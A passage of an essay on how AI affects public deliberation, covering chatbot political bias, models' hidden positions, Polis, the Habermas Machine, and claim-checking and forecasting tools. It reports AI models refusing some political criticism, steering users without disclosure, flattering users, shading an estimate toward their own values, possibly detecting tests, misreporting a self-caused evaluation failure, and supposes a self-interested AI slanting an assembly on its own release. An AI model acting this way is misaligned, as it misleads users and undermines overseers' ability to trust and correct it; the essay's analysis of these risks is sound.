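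Governments may also influence foreign models. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten leading models to write material critical of various governments. Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, says the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments, such as China's and Saudi Arabia's, as permissive ones, such as Japan's and Chile's. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against China's leader or Thailand's king, according to the Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* leaves open whether companies intended these differences.

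In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the statement's premise speculative. Such a policy might deter real distortion, but it would also give the government a say in which answers count as distorted.

These studies didn't cover AI policy, in which governments have strong interests. If two countries were negotiating a joint limit on AI capability, the chatbots people use in each country might favor their own government's position.

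### The model's own position

Pradhan and colleagues, who work at Amazon, measured how far a model's advice follows its own position, wherever that position came from. Their 220 contested questions consisted of 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how much people should trust or rely on AI. Each of six models received every question in four framings:

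- **Forced choice:** the model has to pick a side, which the researchers treat as its own position.
- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the best argument for one side.
- **Hypothetical:** the user has been asked the question, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the user faces the decision in real life, leans towards one side and wants the same help.

In the last three framings, the researchers tried both sides. Two other models scored each reply from −4, for strong support of the side the model had rejected, to +4, for strong support of the side it had picked. Each pair of scores gives two measures:

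own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

Here a is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and b is the score when the user leans the other way. Suppose a model argues strongly against cancelling student debt whatever the user thinks. Then a and b are both 4, so its own influence is 4 and the ask influence is 0. Grok 4.6 did this, and began every reply on the subject with "No". If a model instead gives each user a strong case for what they already believe, a is 4 and b is −4, so its own influence is 0 and the ask influence is 4.

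The second pattern is sycophancy. A sycophantic adviser makes people more confident in the views they already hold, whereas an adviser that steers pulls everyone towards one answer. A legislature that relied on a sycophantic adviser would split as before, but its members would have heard fewer objections to their own views.

All six models could argue either side when asked to, so the differences in the table don't come from a lack of ability. The first three columns of figures cover policy questions in the hypothetical framing. The last column covers all five subjects and shows how often a model's reply, when it criticised the user's position, also said the model had a view of its own.

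| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | No verdict | Disclosed its view when critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

On policy questions, Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, while Claude and Muse usually gave no verdict, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude on only 4%. The models held back most on policy, and they pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy.

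Undisclosed steering is advice that favours the AI system's own position without disclosing that the system has one. In the hypothetical framing, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model disagreed with it, but only 16% when the model agreed. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% never mentioned that the model had its own position. Models stated their own view about twice as often in the advice framing, but still in only 15% of all replies.

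The 85% includes some open disagreement. Someone who gets a flat "No" from Grok knows that Grok disagrees, though they may mistake its opinion for a fact. In other replies, the AI's influence is harder to notice. When two users asked whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay, Claude offered to test each user's view and then nudged both towards "acceptable".

A model that pushes one side may also be right, for example on the "contested" question of whether to stand in the aisle while the plane is still taxiing. Pradhan and colleagues used one English wording for each framing and only AI judges, so the exact percentages could change with other wordings or human judges.

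The study also looked directly for the hidden position in the three models whose internal activity could be inspected. Ministral followed users' views on policy almost perfectly, yet a simple statistical test of its internal activity could identify its own side 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. Pushing that activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice of both Ministral and Qwen, which shows that the position affects what users read. A regulator could use such a test to look for undisclosed positions, but would need access to internal activity that companies rarely give for their best models.

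One of the 20 questions about AI's authority is whether to trust an AI over a confident friend when they disagree. As in the other subjects, all six models moved away from the user's view and towards their own when the user asked for help instead of an argument. Pradhan and colleagues plot these results but don't give separate numbers for them. Their two measures capture how hard a model pushes its position but not what that position is, so the study doesn't show whether the models favour more or less authority for AI. Still, people who ask an AI how far to trust AI get advice that depends partly on the AI's own view, and most of the models rarely disclose that they have one.

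### Goals of its own

Betley and colleagues used a question about giraffes to show how a model's values can change its answer. They asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate step by step to 36 million, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was ignoring the bet.

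A preference for good causes presumably comes from training, and it is very different from a plan to gain power. But the same mechanism would work for other values. A system that valued its own continued operation could shade an estimate of AI risk, and few users could tell. Finke and Casper raise a related possibility, that a model protects its maker's reputation to help itself survive, but they have no evidence for or against it.

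If an adviser close to superintelligence had such goals, its stake would be larger than any company's, because a legislator might be asking it whether to shut it down. The adviser would also be better at detecting an audit. Among the four companies with biased models, the newest and most capable models were the least biased. Developers may be fixing the problem, or the models may be getting better at detecting tests. At least 23 replies from two Claude models included a remark that the news story might be a test of whether the model would believe it.

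### Every adviser has interests

Drug companies, trade unions and professors who need grants all have a stake in the advice they give, and people have learned to allow for it. It helps that most people know whom a lobbyist works for, and that other lobbyists argue the opposite case. A chatbot, by contrast, can give the same slanted answer to millions of people, who may trust it because it was right about other things, such as their taxes.

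A slant matters only if it affects what people think. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that even ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can influence people's social and political opinions. In a study described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, biased suggestions for finishing a sentence shifted people's views on issues such as the death penalty, and few noticed. The effect may be much smaller when the slant appears only in passing, as in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

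AI advisers are at least easier to audit than lobbyists. Betley and colleagues could ask a model the same question repeatedly, changing only the company's name.

### Warnings against interest

A sceptic could also point out that the 241 models in Kauk's study mostly named loss of control over AI as the likeliest cause of a catastrophe, an answer that does not promote AI. People are right to give extra weight to advisers who speak against their own interests. Suppose an AI adviser calls 95% of safe models safe, but also 60% of unsafe ones. A legislator who starts from even odds should be only 61% sure that a model is safe when the adviser calls it safe, but 89% sure that it is unsafe when the adviser calls it unsafe.

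A general warning does an AI company little harm, though, and may even make its products seem powerful. Finke and Casper found leniency on more specific questions, such as whether a particular scandal is a reason to boycott the company or replace its leaders. The same model can give users a 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe and reassurance that its maker has done nothing to worry about.

### Competition and disclosure

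Users can get around a model's bias towards its maker by asking a competitor's model, and Finke and Casper recommend that journalists and researchers do so. This doesn't help with a slant that all the models share. Suppose three companies' models each overrate every AI company's safety by 8 points out of 100, and their own maker's by another 6. Averaging the three models' ratings of one of these companies reduces the second error to 2 points but leaves the first at 8. Enthusiasm for AI and support for existing policies are both shared errors. All 11 models in the study by Trabelsi and colleagues leaned towards AI, and only about 6% of the variation in answers to Wynes's policy dilemmas depended on which chatbot answered.

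Disclosure is useful but limited. In Finke and Casper's audit, Claude sometimes reminded users that Anthropic had made it and that they should treat its analysis with suspicion. No other model did this. But users can't tell from such a reminder how large the slant is. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

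For some tasks, users can remove the information that causes the bias. When Betley and colleagues told Claude to load only the data it needed for a fair assessment, it stopped favouring answers based on their labels. OpenAI's agent stopped only when given a stricter instruction that named the permitted columns. But users can't ask a model about AI regulation without revealing that the question is about AI.

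Published audits would help more than a reminder, because a legislator could learn from them how large the slant is and in which direction. The audits would have to be repeated for every new model and cover AI laws as well as scandals. They would also need judges from outside the industry. Finke and Casper's judges were models from the same seven companies. They didn't favour their own makers, but they could still share a bias in favour of AI.

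## AI tools for group deliberation

The fifth premise of the argument for decline is that the counterweights are too weak. One possible counterweight is the deliberation tool, software that helps a group exchange views, for example by summarising or translating them, moderating discussion, or drafting common statements. Someone who asks a chatbot about an AI bill gets advice from one source, whereas a deliberation tool is supposed to put that person in touch with other citizens.

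AI could do every job in a citizens' assembly, and in each job it can either help people or replace them.

| Job | AI helps | AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Balances a random sample by age and region | Simulates citizens instead of inviting them |
| Briefing | Explains material that outside experts have vetted | Writes the only account that people read |
| Translating | Lets people talk across languages | Rewrites what someone meant |
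| Moderating | Runs the queue and invites quiet members to speak | Chooses which arguments the group hears |
| Clustering opinions | Shows who votes alike | Announces what "the public" thinks |
| Drafting | Offers drafts that the group can edit or reject | Writes a verdict that people merely approve |
| Deciding | Counts votes | Casts them |

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) distinguishes AI that finds agreement in what people have said from AI that generates its own consensus. The second kind risks replacing deliberation, even if everybody likes the result.

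*Habermolt* (2026) goes well past that line by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that human attention limits other tools because they still require people to read, write and come back. But AI stand-ins have not represented people very faithfully so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents from the survey records of South Koreans who had served on a 2017 panel debating whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents did not match the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed.

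The evidence that AI can help groups deliberate is strongest for moderation. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform where groups of 8 to 15 people talk by video without a human moderator. The software manages the speaking queue, cuts off monologues, flags abuse and prompts quiet members, while the group votes on when to move on. In a Finnish trial cited in the paper, researchers randomly assigned people to this platform, a video call with a human moderator or an in-person meeting. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three.

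### How Polis maps opinions

Polis is an open-source program for consulting hundreds or thousands of people at once. It became famous in Taiwan, where the civic project vTaiwan used it to consult the public on regulating Uber.

The organiser starts with a set of short statements, such as "AI companies should pay for outside safety tests". Participants see them one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which prevents quarrels. The votes form a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most of the grid is empty because few people vote on every statement.

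Polis then shrinks the grid to a flat map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people differ most. If people who want outside tests also tend to want a licensing law, a single direction can largely represent their votes on both statements. People who vote alike end up close together on the map. To find groups, the program places a few centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats until the groups settle.

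Finally, Polis looks for statements that have support across the groups. Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20. Statement A is supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one, or 74% of people overall. Statement B is supported by 65% of each group. An ordinary poll would rank A first. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, so it ranks B first, with a score of 0.42 against 0.09 for A.

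A small group can therefore stop the majority's favourite from passing as common ground. But *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the procedure "minimally reflective", and participants can indeed vote without hearing an argument. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the mapping method wasn't designed for yes-or-no votes and doesn't guarantee that the map represents everyone fairly.

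A deliberation tool's settings affect which statements participants see. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, typically with a few hundred participants and about 130 statements. Polis is more likely to show statements that people have already agreed with. If ten people unanimously accept one statement and ten unanimously reject another, the first is 121 times as likely to come up next, other things being equal. A warning that its first ten readers reject as absurd will therefore rarely be shown again, even if the eleventh could have explained why it was right. From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug disabled this weighting, so a consultation held then could have shown people quite different statements from one held at another time with identical settings.

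Polis also looks for two to five groups, so it will normally divide even a public that agrees. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes and got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily better, but when an official reports that "the public falls into two camps", the division may be a product of the software. The organisers write the opening statements and can reject new ones without telling the people who proposed them.

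### How the Habermas Machine writes a common statement

Unlike Polis, which sorts statements that people have written, the Habermas Machine writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind, named it after Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The system works with groups of about five people, who never talk to each other directly.

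Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the statements. The system then uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election.

The voting rule makes a big difference to which statement wins. Suppose five people are considering three statements about a powerful AI system: "ban it", "release it" and "release it after outside tests". Two people prefer a ban, then tests, then release. Two prefer release, then tests, then a ban. The fifth prefers tests, then a ban, then release. Only one person puts tests first, but tests beat a ban by three votes to two and beat release by the same margin. Under the kind of rule the machine uses, a statement that beats every other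 head to head wins, so tests would win.

The members rank the best candidate statements themselves, then criticize the winner. The machine uses their critiques to write revised statements, which the members also rank. They then choose between the first winner and the winning revision. A round takes about 15 minutes.

The researchers compared the machine with people by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each a mediator, with some training and a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest win over amateurs, though neither side's statement went through the critique stage. In other groups, which did use that stage, people chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time.

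Groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in a hundred switching to the majority. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups showed signs of similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from good mediation rather than from AI specifically.

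On average, the machine's statements gave minority views at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and by a measure based on wording, their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques.

The last trial was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions they discussed nine questions, and there was some evidence of a shared shift in opinion on five. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't move. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding, and the machine doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine looks for common ground among people assumed to be informed already.

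The trial's measures don't detect when a group agrees on something false, which is a serious gap for decisions about AI. Five people who all believe that a failed safety test was a success can reach a warm and unanimous agreement, and it would score as progress on every measure.

Later work has mostly concerned whether the method can scale and what it is for. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that seeking approval in large groups might produce short, bland statements, and that participants might misstate their opinions to influence the result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises objections of principle from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing what to optimise is itself political. Other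 designers have moved away from consensus statements. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), in July 2025 Washington, DC began using a platform whose AI questions users about their views in a Socratic dialogue.

### What people decided about AI

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, gives them balanced briefings, lets them talk in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants held on the Stanford platform up to the end of 2025, eleven of them about AI. The table shows some of the polls on AI. The details of the last three polls come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* and *People Shaping AI*.

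| Date | Subject | Participants | Control group | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | How chatbots should behave | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | 1,108 | Meta |
| March 2024 | AI regulation | 468 in Taiwan | – | Taiwan's digital ministry |
| October 2024 | AI agents | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 | Meta |
| October 2025 | Colorado's AI law | 254 in the US, 52 of them from Colorado | 340 | – |
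| November 2025 | AI agents | 503 in India and the US | – | Meta, Microsoft and four other companies |

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these in detail. Participants spent a weekend considering 38 proposals, such as requiring chatbots to tell users that they are bots. Afterwards, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 66% to 75% in Spain, and by four to five points in Brazil and Germany. Participants had also learned about drawbacks, since agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States. Yet in all four countries, fewer people than before agreed that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically.

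It's hard to say whether these changes reflect better judgment. The share of people who had ever used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys, so some of the new optimism may come from trying one. An outside committee vetted the briefings, but Meta, which sells AI products, helped run the event and chose the countries.

At the November 2025 forum, people favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical or financial uses if, for instance, the agent needed approval before completing an action. This answer is sensible and usable, but it responds to a narrow set of questions. The guiding questions listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them, and neither covered whether companies should build fewer of them.

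Taiwan has combined the two approaches. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan meeting on AI governance that began with the five statements that had divided people most on Polis. Only 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market, and the group remained polarised. Starting with the most divisive statements is a good way to avoid superficial agreement, because participants can't settle for what they already agree on.

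### The case for deliberation at scale

Enríquez and colleagues start from the tradeoff in existing methods between how well people deliberate and how many can take part. A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members, so it leaves out almost everyone affected by its decision. Public comment periods are open to everyone, but people submit their views without reading anyone else's.

They argue that AI can ease this trade-off because it can prompt people to reflect on their first reactions, summarise thousands of contributions, and moderate thousands of small groups at once. Each extra participant then requires a little computing power instead of a facilitator's time.

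Four principles are meant to keep this from turning into rule by machine:

- **Agency:** AI must not manipulate people or hide options from them.
- **Mutual respect:** it should keep discussion civil without suppressing disagreement.
- **Equality:** everyone should have the same chance to speak and be heard, whatever their language or education.
- **Augmentation:** it should help citizens to inform themselves and argue, not do these things for them.

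There is evidence that some parts of AI-assisted deliberation work. In a study of Americans arguing about gun control, an AI suggested more polite wording, and people accepted about two-thirds of its suggestions. Summerfield and colleagues report that this improved the conversations, and Enríquez and colleagues add that it didn't change participants' views on policy. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that 962 Americans in a deliberative poll on climate policy, held on the Stanford platform, changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Enríquez and colleagues claim only that these parts work in well-designed settings.

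The argument for AI moderation is about cost, so it is weakest for the rarest and most important decisions. A country that holds one assembly of 1,000 people on superintelligence needs about a hundred human facilitators for a few weekends, which any rich country can afford. AI moderation becomes necessary only if millions of people take part or an assembly has to meet every few months because AI is changing so fast.

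### An assembly on releasing a superintelligent system

Suppose that in 2045 a government asks 1,000 randomly chosen citizens whether a company should be allowed to release a superintelligent system. An AI system from the same company writes the briefing, moderates their discussions in groups of ten and drafts the verdict.

The people at all hundred tables read the same briefing, so if it leaves out a test that the new system failed, probably no one will discuss that test. In today's polls, outside academics and campaigners vet the briefing. By 2045 they might use an AI system to vet it too.

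The moderator's influence is harder to see. The Stanford platform sends private prompts to quiet participants and can suggest an argument that the group has neglected. These arguments currently come from a list that people vetted in advance. If the moderator were free to invent them, it could encourage supporters of release in one group and calm worried participants in another, and participants would see only their own prompts.

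An AI system has the most opportunity to slant a deliberation when it drafts the group's verdict. If it writes 32 candidates and several would be about equally popular, it can choose the one it prefers, and the citizens will approve it by a large majority. Tessler and colleagues found no sign in 2024 that slanted statements had driven people's changes of opinion, but their system was much weaker and had nothing to gain from the answers.

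The first premise of the argument for decline applies to this assembly because one system supplies the information, and the fourth applies because that system has a stake in the verdict. The second applies less, since people hear from strangers whose lives and worries differ from their own. Whether the third applies depends on what the citizens do. If they cross-examine engineers for three weekends, they get practice in checking claims, which chatbot users rarely get, but they get no such practice if they just read a fluent draft and click "approve".

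### Fifty people who noticed something

In an assembly like this, the most valuable contribution might come from a small minority. For example, 50 of the 1,000 citizens might have independently spotted the same flaw in the company's safety argument and been seated at random tables.

For groups this large, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. The machine would first find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and then among the ten resulting statements. If a concern needs only one supporter at each stage, the flaw will appear in about 40 of the hundred table statements and will almost certainly reach the final verdict. If a concern needs three supporters out of ten, only about one table will report the flaw, and it will be dropped at the next stage. The citizens and what they know are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the threshold decides whether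 the public hears about the flaw.

A language model asked for a summary may apply such a threshold even though no one chose it. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries systematically under-represent minority views and change with the order of the input. The Habermas Machine did better, but it worked with groups of five.

Defenders reply that people can check the machine's work. Tessler and colleagues would let participants inspect the statements at every stage and correct the machine's predictions about what they think. They also say that evaluating a statement based on 1,000 opinions is already challenging, though checking it for missing views may be easier than it sounds. The average opinion in the 2024 trials was 65 words long, so 1,000 of them would total about 65,000 words, which one person can read in a day. Someone who reads only 60, picked at random, has about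 a 95% chance of seeing a view that 50 of the 1,000 people hold, and can object if the statement omits it. A sample is much less likely to catch a flaw that only one citizen has noticed, so for a decision of this importance several people should read everything.

Another safeguard is to offer rival drafts instead of a single recommendation. Suppose a briefing is misleading one time in ten, and every table believes what it reads. With a single briefing, the whole assembly is misled 10% of the time. With five independent briefings, each given to a fifth of the tables, a majority of tables is misled less than 1% of the time. But briefings from five AI companies wouldn't be independent, and all five companies would have an interest in the precedent. It would be better for the company, its fiercest critics and a foreign safety institute to each write a briefing, using whatever AI they like, and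 for the tables to compare all three. Using several models helps mainly when people with opposing interests choose and instruct them.

### Who turns up, and who listens

Even good deliberation tools do little for a society if few people use them. The Stanford platform had a little over 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025, a tiny fraction of the number of people who use chatbots. For the 2023 poll on chatbots, a polling company interviewed about 16,000 people, and fewer than one in ten took part. Weighting can correct for differences in age and education, but not for differences in willingness to spend a weekend discussing AI.

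*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, and expected it to be worse than one run by humans. These responses depended on their attitudes to AI. An AI-run assembly on superintelligence would therefore tend to put off the citizens who distrust AI most, which alone would justify paying for human moderators.

Governments can also ignore the result. In 2012 about two-thirds of voters in an Icelandic referendum backed a draft constitution written by a council of 25 citizens, but parliament never adopted it. Colorado is a less obvious case. The deliberative poll on its AI law gave ordinary residents a say, but the plan to replace the law came from a working group of business, education and consumer-rights advocates convened by the governor, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes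 to Colorado AI regulations*. The advocates may well have read the poll, but the residents who took part in it were not in the group.

A legislature could reduce this risk by promising, before an assembly meets, to vote on its recommendations by a fixed date and to publish reasons for any it rejects. For an assembly on superintelligence, the company would also have to promise not to release the system before that vote.

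## AI tools for checking claims and forecasting

AI tools for checking claims and forecasting would improve the evidence people reason from. Deliberation tools help people exchange what they already know, which does little for an assembly whose members have all read the same misleading briefing. Forethought, a non-profit that researches the transition to advanced AI, has drawn up some of the most detailed plans for claim-checking and forecasting tools, in a series introduced by *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). Early versions of several tools exist, but none works across the whole internet as Forethought would like.

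### How Community Notes picks a note

One design would extend Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, to everything people read online. X users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate them. X attaches a note to a post only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, so the larger camp can't decide alone, much as on Polis.

At the core of the method is a formula that predicts how each person will rate each note:

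rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. If the rater and the note lean the same way, the last term raises the predicted rating. The note's own score, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain, and it generally has to reach about 0.4. The program works out viewpoints from which raters tend to rate notes alike, without using data on their politics.

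Suppose a post claims that the SAFE AI Act would ban chatbots, and 70 raters support the act while 30 oppose it. One note calls the post's author an industry stooge, and 95% of supporters and 5% of opponents find it helpful, or 68% of all raters. Another note quotes the bill, and 65% of each camp finds it helpful. A majority vote would rank the insult first. But if the average rating is 0.2, all raters are equally generous and the program places the camps at +1 and −1, the insult scores 0.30 and the quotation 0.45, so only the quotation appears.

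Community Notes on X seem to work when they appear, but few do. Longterm Wiki's *Community Notes for Everything*, a secondary source, says that notes reduce retweets by 25–50%, but that X shows only 8.3% of the notes people write. At those rates, if every misleading post got one proposed note and the ones X shows appeared immediately, retweets of misleading posts would fall by only about 2–4% overall.

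AI could help write more notes and publish them sooner. According to Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), bots began writing notes on X in late 2025, and people find some of them helpful. People rate these notes in the same way as any others. Forethought proposes speeding up the rating stage too, using software that predicts which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful and publishes those before the ratings come in. It estimates the cost of checking a post and drafting a note at one to ten cents.

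This selection rule measures whether both camps accept a note, not whether it's true, so it can block a correct note that one camp rejects. Agreement between opponents is still good evidence, because they rarely share a bias. It would be much weaker evidence if both camps asked the same chatbot before rating, because they could then agree by repeating the same mistake.

### Rhetoric, track records and sources

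Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading. The software would split a text into separate claims, including implied ones, and retrieve the passages the text cites. It would then look for faults such as loaded language, selective quotation and misused statistics, and flag the ones most worth the reader's attention. If a company claimed in a report that a new method "virtually eliminates risk", the software could show the reader that the cited study tested only one kind of risk.

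Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading, about 600 sentences, might take three million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, so the check could cost up to $120. Few people would pay that to read the news, but if 12,000 readers split the cost, each would pay a cent. A legislature could easily afford to have a safety report checked.

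AI tools for checking claims would have trouble noticing omissions, such as a failed test that a company leaves out of its report. To catch these, they would need a list of tests that the company had registered before running them.

Reliability tracking software would collect past statements by public figures and organisations and compare their factual claims with primary sources, their predictions with events and their promises with what they did. Readers might learn that an AI executive is accurate about chips but always too optimistic about release dates. Speakers could game a simple score by stating only the obvious or deleting predictions that proved wrong, so Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes past claims.

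Provenance tracing would follow a claim back to the original evidence. Suppose a legislator reads in five articles that a model passed 98% of its safety tests. If the tracer shows that all five rely on one company press release, the legislator learns that they have only one source and that it has a stake in the answer. Provenance tracing is the best remedy of the four for correlated error because it would show people when seemingly separate sources are the same.

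A tool that traces claims to their sources may also be the hardest to build, since errors accumulate along a chain of sources. Software that follows each link correctly 95% of the time would get a chain of ten links right only about 60% of the time. AI answers often have no visible chain. Forethought would treat answers without sources as weak evidence, which would encourage developers to make them traceable. Tracing could also reveal when an answer depends on which sources were free to read. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes how AI models in Japan recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models had access to the party's website but to very little from established newspapers.

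### Does easy checking reward honesty?

Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* argues that society might settle into a state that rewards honesty if it became easy to see who is trustworthy. Most of the benefit would then come from deterring false claims. Forethought compares this dynamic to corruption. People find lies shocking and investigate them when they are rare, so honesty is usually the best policy. As lies become common, each one draws less attention, and lying often benefits the liar.

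Tools that make claims easier to check deter lying only if people still punish liars. Suppose a false claim about safety earns a company $1 million and costs it $4 million if someone exposes it. Lying pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%, so tools that raised the chance from 10% to 40% would make lying unprofitable. But if people are so used to lies that exposure costs only $500,000, the company profits from lying even when it is certain to be caught.

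AI tools for checking claims could also push dishonesty towards claims that are hard to check. A company might stop exaggerating its test results and instead promise that its next model will be safe, which nobody could refute until it was too late.

### Where AI improves fastest

AI tools might be least reliable on these questions. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argues that AI is worse than people at philosophy and skewed even more than they are towards short tasks with easily verified results. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

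One likely reason is a training method that relies on automatic marking. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works very well for proofs, but no program can mark an essay on how rival countries would respond to a pause in AI development. People can rate such essays, though training on their ratings rewards whatever they find convincing, and bad arguments often convince them as much as good ones.

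Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October 2026 the two leading models met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that require judgment. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

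*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a tool for checking AI.

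These results fit Dai's argument but don't prove it. Models may do badly at open-ended work because they lack background knowledge that the staff share, rather than because such work is hard to mark. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score also rose by 17 points in a month, which is not slow. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 often as good as an expert and says its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors. That is progress, though subtler mistakes are harder for users to catch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but unwise, and good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. One would expect this if training rewards high marks.

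A checking tool also needs to decline questions it can't answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%, meaning that when the model didn't answer a factual question correctly, 59% of the time it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The share of its answers that are wrong also depends on how many questions it gets right. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. One gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest and the other to 4%, the rate Artificial Analysis found for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. The first model's answers are right 63% of the time, and the second's are right 96% of the time.

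Dai's argument can't explain this difference, because answers to factual questions are easy to score. The difference may depend on how developers score them. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", guessing can only raise a model's score. Developers could probably fix this problem much more easily than a lack of judgment.

### Forecasts on demand

Forecasting is a better test of judgment because it covers politics and economics, and events eventually show who was right. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness proposes a tool that would make forecasts as easy to get as search results. If someone asked whether AI will still be under human control in five years, the tool would turn this into questions with definite answers, such as whether any leading laboratory will report an escaped agent before 2028. It would look up how often similar things have happened,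 search for recent evidence, give a probability and explain how its questions differ from the original one. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that today's AI forecasters are mostly ordinary models with added software that guides them through a long research process.

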